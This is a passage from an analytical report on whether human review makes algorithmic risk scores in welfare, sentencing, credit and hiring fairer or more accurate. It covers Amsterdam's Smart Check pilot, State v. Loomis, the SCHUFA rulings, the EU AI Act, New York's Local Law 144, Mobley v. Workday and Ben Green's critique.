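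It is also unclear whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them, so the city could no longer compare the two, but also that the model's success rate was about the same as theirs. If the model did replace them, the caseworkers' results must come from another period, and a change in the applicants could have affected the comparison. The comparison would be much stronger evidence that the model was no better if caseworkers had screened the same applications.

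### The return to caseworkers

Amsterdam ended the experiment and left the first screening to caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. In its summary of the investigation, however, it says the city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, amid growing political pressure.

Amsterdam had strong reasons, by its own standards, to stop the pilot. The city had set out to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups fairly, and the pilot failed on all three. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had described the approach as scientific, saying the city would "see if it was going to work", so it made sense to stop when the results were bad.

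Opponents had wanted Smart Check to end for reasons that better results would not have changed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought using such a model on real people raised fundamental problems that no technical change could fix. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Officials in the childcare scandal had done something close to that when they could not explain a high score. Smart Check did at least show which facts had produced a score.

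The argument against ending the pilot is that the city went back to a process it knew to be biased without fixing that bias. Engineers can rerun a model on old applications with a new cutoff or new weights and see within hours who would have been flagged. Caseworkers' habits are harder to measure and take longer to change.

This is a good reason to keep testing the caseworkers, but a weak one for keeping the model. The corrected model had the same kind of bias as the caseworkers and flagged more people. A version with a higher cutoff might have done better, but the city would have had to try it on another group of applicants. One correction had already looked successful on past data and then failed on new applications. The city could instead investigate a small random sample of applications each year, including some that caseworkers would have passed. That would show which errors caseworkers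 miss and whom they wrongly suspect, but it would also mean investigating some people whom nobody had reason to doubt.

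## Laws that require a human to decide

In all three Dutch systems, an official decided how to act on the score. Many laws rely on such an official as the main safeguard against a faulty score. Their requirements range from giving independent reasons for a decision to staying alert to the risk of relying too much on the score. None of the rules described here requires evidence that the official's decisions are better than decisions based on the score alone.

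### State v. Loomis

The leading American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. The trial judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

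Loomis objected that the formula was a trade secret, that it scored him as a member of a group, and that it used his gender. The court rejected all three objections but limited how judges may use the scores. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the opinion as published by FindLaw, bars judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat a score as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

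In Wisconsin, every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that the tool's maker keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The warnings also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on the state's population, and that it was built for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

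These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust a score but no way to correct it. The judge learns that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, but not by how much or whether it has done so for this defendant. The court also cited guidance predicting that corrections staff would disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and it expected judges to use similar discretion. However, the rate of overrides does not show whether the overrides are good decisions.

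The limits are also hard to apply. Judges may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison but not to determine whether someone goes to prison, and for a borderline offender those are the same decision. Judges must have independent reasons for the sentence, but in a close case a judge can find good reasons for either sentence, and the score may still determine which one she gives.

The trial judge said afterwards that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people often misjudge how much advice has influenced them, as volunteers did in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment.

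In separate opinions, two justices addressed the judge's task. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, though an appeal court would struggle to tell which a judge had done. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also noted that the court had refused a brief from the company that made COMPAS, then repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

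### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

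Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a firm could try to evade it by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's data protection authorities try to prevent this with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. The guidelines do not specify what happens when one company produces the score and another makes the decision.

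The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either the bank, which had never seen the formula, or the agency, which would owe none because it had decided nothing. Involving an employee at the bank therefore does not by itself take a score outside Article 22.

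The court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, which was enough to meet the test. Most of the officials in earlier sections would be harder to classify, because agreeing with a score does not prove heavy reliance on it, and few lenders or agencies have measured reliance with a trial like Dane County's.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an account she could understand of how the agency had used her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid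 bill, but giving her a complicated formula would not be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

An explanation like that would also help reviewing officials. In the childcare benefits scandal, they did not know why an application had scored high. But under the ruling, the right to an explanation belongs to the person scored, who usually learns of the decision only after the official has made it.

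### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, describes the overseer's job in more detail than the GDPR does. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

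Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a system too much. The students in Skitka's flying experiment knew that their aid could be wrong, but this awareness did not protect them. The article also doesn't mention the harm done when an overseer rejects sound recommendations. Its most concrete requirement concerns remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

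The table shows how the Act treats the uses covered in earlier sections.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Filtering job applications or evaluating candidates | High-risk |
| Assessing eligibility for public benefits, or reducing or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Predicting reoffending for law enforcement authorities | High-risk, and banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
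| Helping a court apply the law to the facts | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the high-risk category for credit scoring |
| Selecting cases for administrative tax audits | Generally not high-risk |
| A formula whose rules people wrote entirely by hand | Generally not an AI system, so outside the Act |

The last row matters because many of the tools in use are checklists. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The audit formula in Senegal would probably fall outside that definition. A checklist with weights taken from a statistical analysis is harder to classify, and so is the Dutch student grant profile, whose designers combined staff experience with a small study. It is also unclear whether a tool that only selects which benefit recipients to visit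 counts as assessing their eligibility. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a learned model that screened applications, would be a much clearer case on both points.

A system on the high-risk list is exempt from these duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempt, which excludes most risk scores about people. The European Commission gives the example of a job-matching tool whose users "may rely heavily" on it to get through large numbers of applications. The tool is not exempt, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

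None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and moved the date for the uses listed above to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26, but they weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

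Firms preparing for the new date may treat human oversight as paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams asked to document this oversight often point to an organisational chart. A chart can show who is responsible for a decision, but not whether that person has time to read the file.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring and promotion software only if the employer gives its score enough weight. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by human judgment.

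The law applies if an employer counts a test score for 40% of the decision and an interview and a résumé for 30% each. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and cuts the test to 30%, the law no longer applies, unless the employer also uses the test to overrule other conclusions. Few recruiters use explicit percentages, so employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The managers in the 15 service firms could overrule their test freely, so their employers might well have concluded that the law did not cover it, even though the test made the average hire stay a quarter longer.

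A covered employer must publish a yearly independent audit of the tool for racial and sex bias and notify applicants. The audit examines the tool's results but not whether recruiters correct its bias or add their own. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that considers itself exempt from one that ignores the law.

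Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday, which sells the software but does not hire for its customers, argues in its defence that the customers' recruiters make the decisions.

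In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She held that the complaint plausibly described software "participating in the decision-making process" (quoted by the law firm Seyfarth) by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley allegedly received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law over practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally. She refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

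More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says in the filings that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these applicants. Workday also says recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to examine every job separately. It says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

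That comparison shows less than it seems to, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The useful figure would be how often each group of employers rejected older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. The plaintiffs do not have that figure either. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

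If Workday's argument succeeds, a recruiter's involvement could shield a vendor even when the recruiter follows the software closely. The employer might in turn try to blame the software, though Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind. Some forbid decisions made solely by computer, some stress that the official is free to disagree, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them mistakenly assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong. He reviews the experiments, including his own work with Chen, and concludes that people generally cannot do this reliably, and that explanations and training have not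 solved the problem.

His other objection is that the rules can lead to the adoption of bad tools. A legislature that would refuse to let a dubious formula imprison people may accept it if a judge makes the final decision, even if judges don't catch the formula's errors. The rules also shift blame, because when something goes wrong the agency and the vendor can point to the official who signed. *Loomis* fits this account well. The court approved a tool that its own members could not explain, in large part because judges retained discretion.

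Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could refuse to approve the algorithm.

The evidence in earlier sections supports much of this critique. It undermines a rule that assumes any official with authority and training will improve on any score. It does not show that nobody can oversee algorithms, since a minority of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than the score. Green's point about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools legislatures would have rejected if a human had not been involved.

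### Accountability and tests of oversight

One reply to Green is that accuracy was not the only reason for having a human decide. A judge can give reasons that a defendant can dispute and a higher court can review. A caseworker can listen to a claimant who says the file has the wrong address. Voters or a manager can remove an official who decides badly. These benefits remain even if the official's forecasts are no better than the formula's.

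Having a human in the process does not guarantee accountability, reasons or appeals. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky results is that a recommendation lets judges avoid blame. If so, adding a score makes the human less accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite case, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Appeals also cannot correct every error, such as the biased choice of targets that led a Dutch court to reject evidence from the student grant checks. A law meant to secure reasons and appeals would do better to require them directly.

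The other reply is that agencies can design for skilled oversight and measure it. An agency could take 200 closed cases with known right answers, including 40 that the score got wrong, and mix them into an official's ordinary work. If the official overrides 30 of the 40 wrong scores and 20 of the 160 right ones, 170 decisions are correct, ten more than if the official had always followed the score. An official who overrides 15 wrong scores and 30 right ones makes only 145 correct decisions. Because of selective labels, the method works only where the agency learned the outcome whatever it decided, as with completed inspections. Green's proposal already requires this kind of evidence, so people who give this reply accept his standard and are only more hopeful that some arrangements will meet it.

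These laws may conflict with the most accurate way to divide decisions between people and AI. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent only the rest to people. For decisions with serious effects on people, Article 22 would allow that only under one of its exceptions. A society might still prefer to have a human decide every case for the sake of fairness or dignity, but in some settings that would lead to more mistakes.

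### Should governments ban risk profiling?

In its June 2026 press release *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law*, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in crime control, social security fraud detection and migration, "even when humans make the final decisions". The ban would cover simple rules as well as learned models, so it would include points-based checklists, which the AI Act might not cover. It would not apply to hiring.

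Amnesty's scientific objection is that nobody can measure crime or fraud well enough to predict them, so designers use substitutes such as rearrest, which reflect where the police already look. Its moral objection, set out in the full report, *Automating Suspicion* (2026), is that profiling singles people out for resembling past offenders, not for anything they have done. On this view, correcting the data would not help because the inequality lies in the society that produced the data. Human review would not help because the system has already made the person a suspect by the time a reviewer sees the file.

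Court scores are weak to moderate predictors, but they do better than chance, and missed court dates are not hard to record, so Amnesty's claim that these tools are "consistently inaccurate" is too sweeping. Its claim that governments have published little evidence of benefits is better supported, and the results from Virginia and Amsterdam were disappointing.

The main counter-argument is that officials who don't use scores also profile people. The Wisconsin court noted in *Loomis* that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. In the Dutch student grant checks, staff added more bias than the profile did. An agency that scrapped its formula but kept its staff's habits could discriminate more and leave less of a record to prove it.

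A ban is still defensible, because an agency has other ways to choose whom to check. It could follow up concrete discrepancies, such as declared sales below what customers report paying. Amnesty's definition of profiling doesn't seem to cover such checks. The agency could also choose people at random, which treats everyone alike but costs more. At the rates found in the Dutch student grant checks, catching 100 violators at random would take about 2,700 visits instead of about 270, and most of those visits would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

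A bail judge must decide about every defendant, and the law requires her to consider whether that person will come back to court. If the score were banned, she would still have to make that prediction herself. If she resembles most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, she would probably detain some of the wrong people, and her mistakes would be harder to detect without a score.
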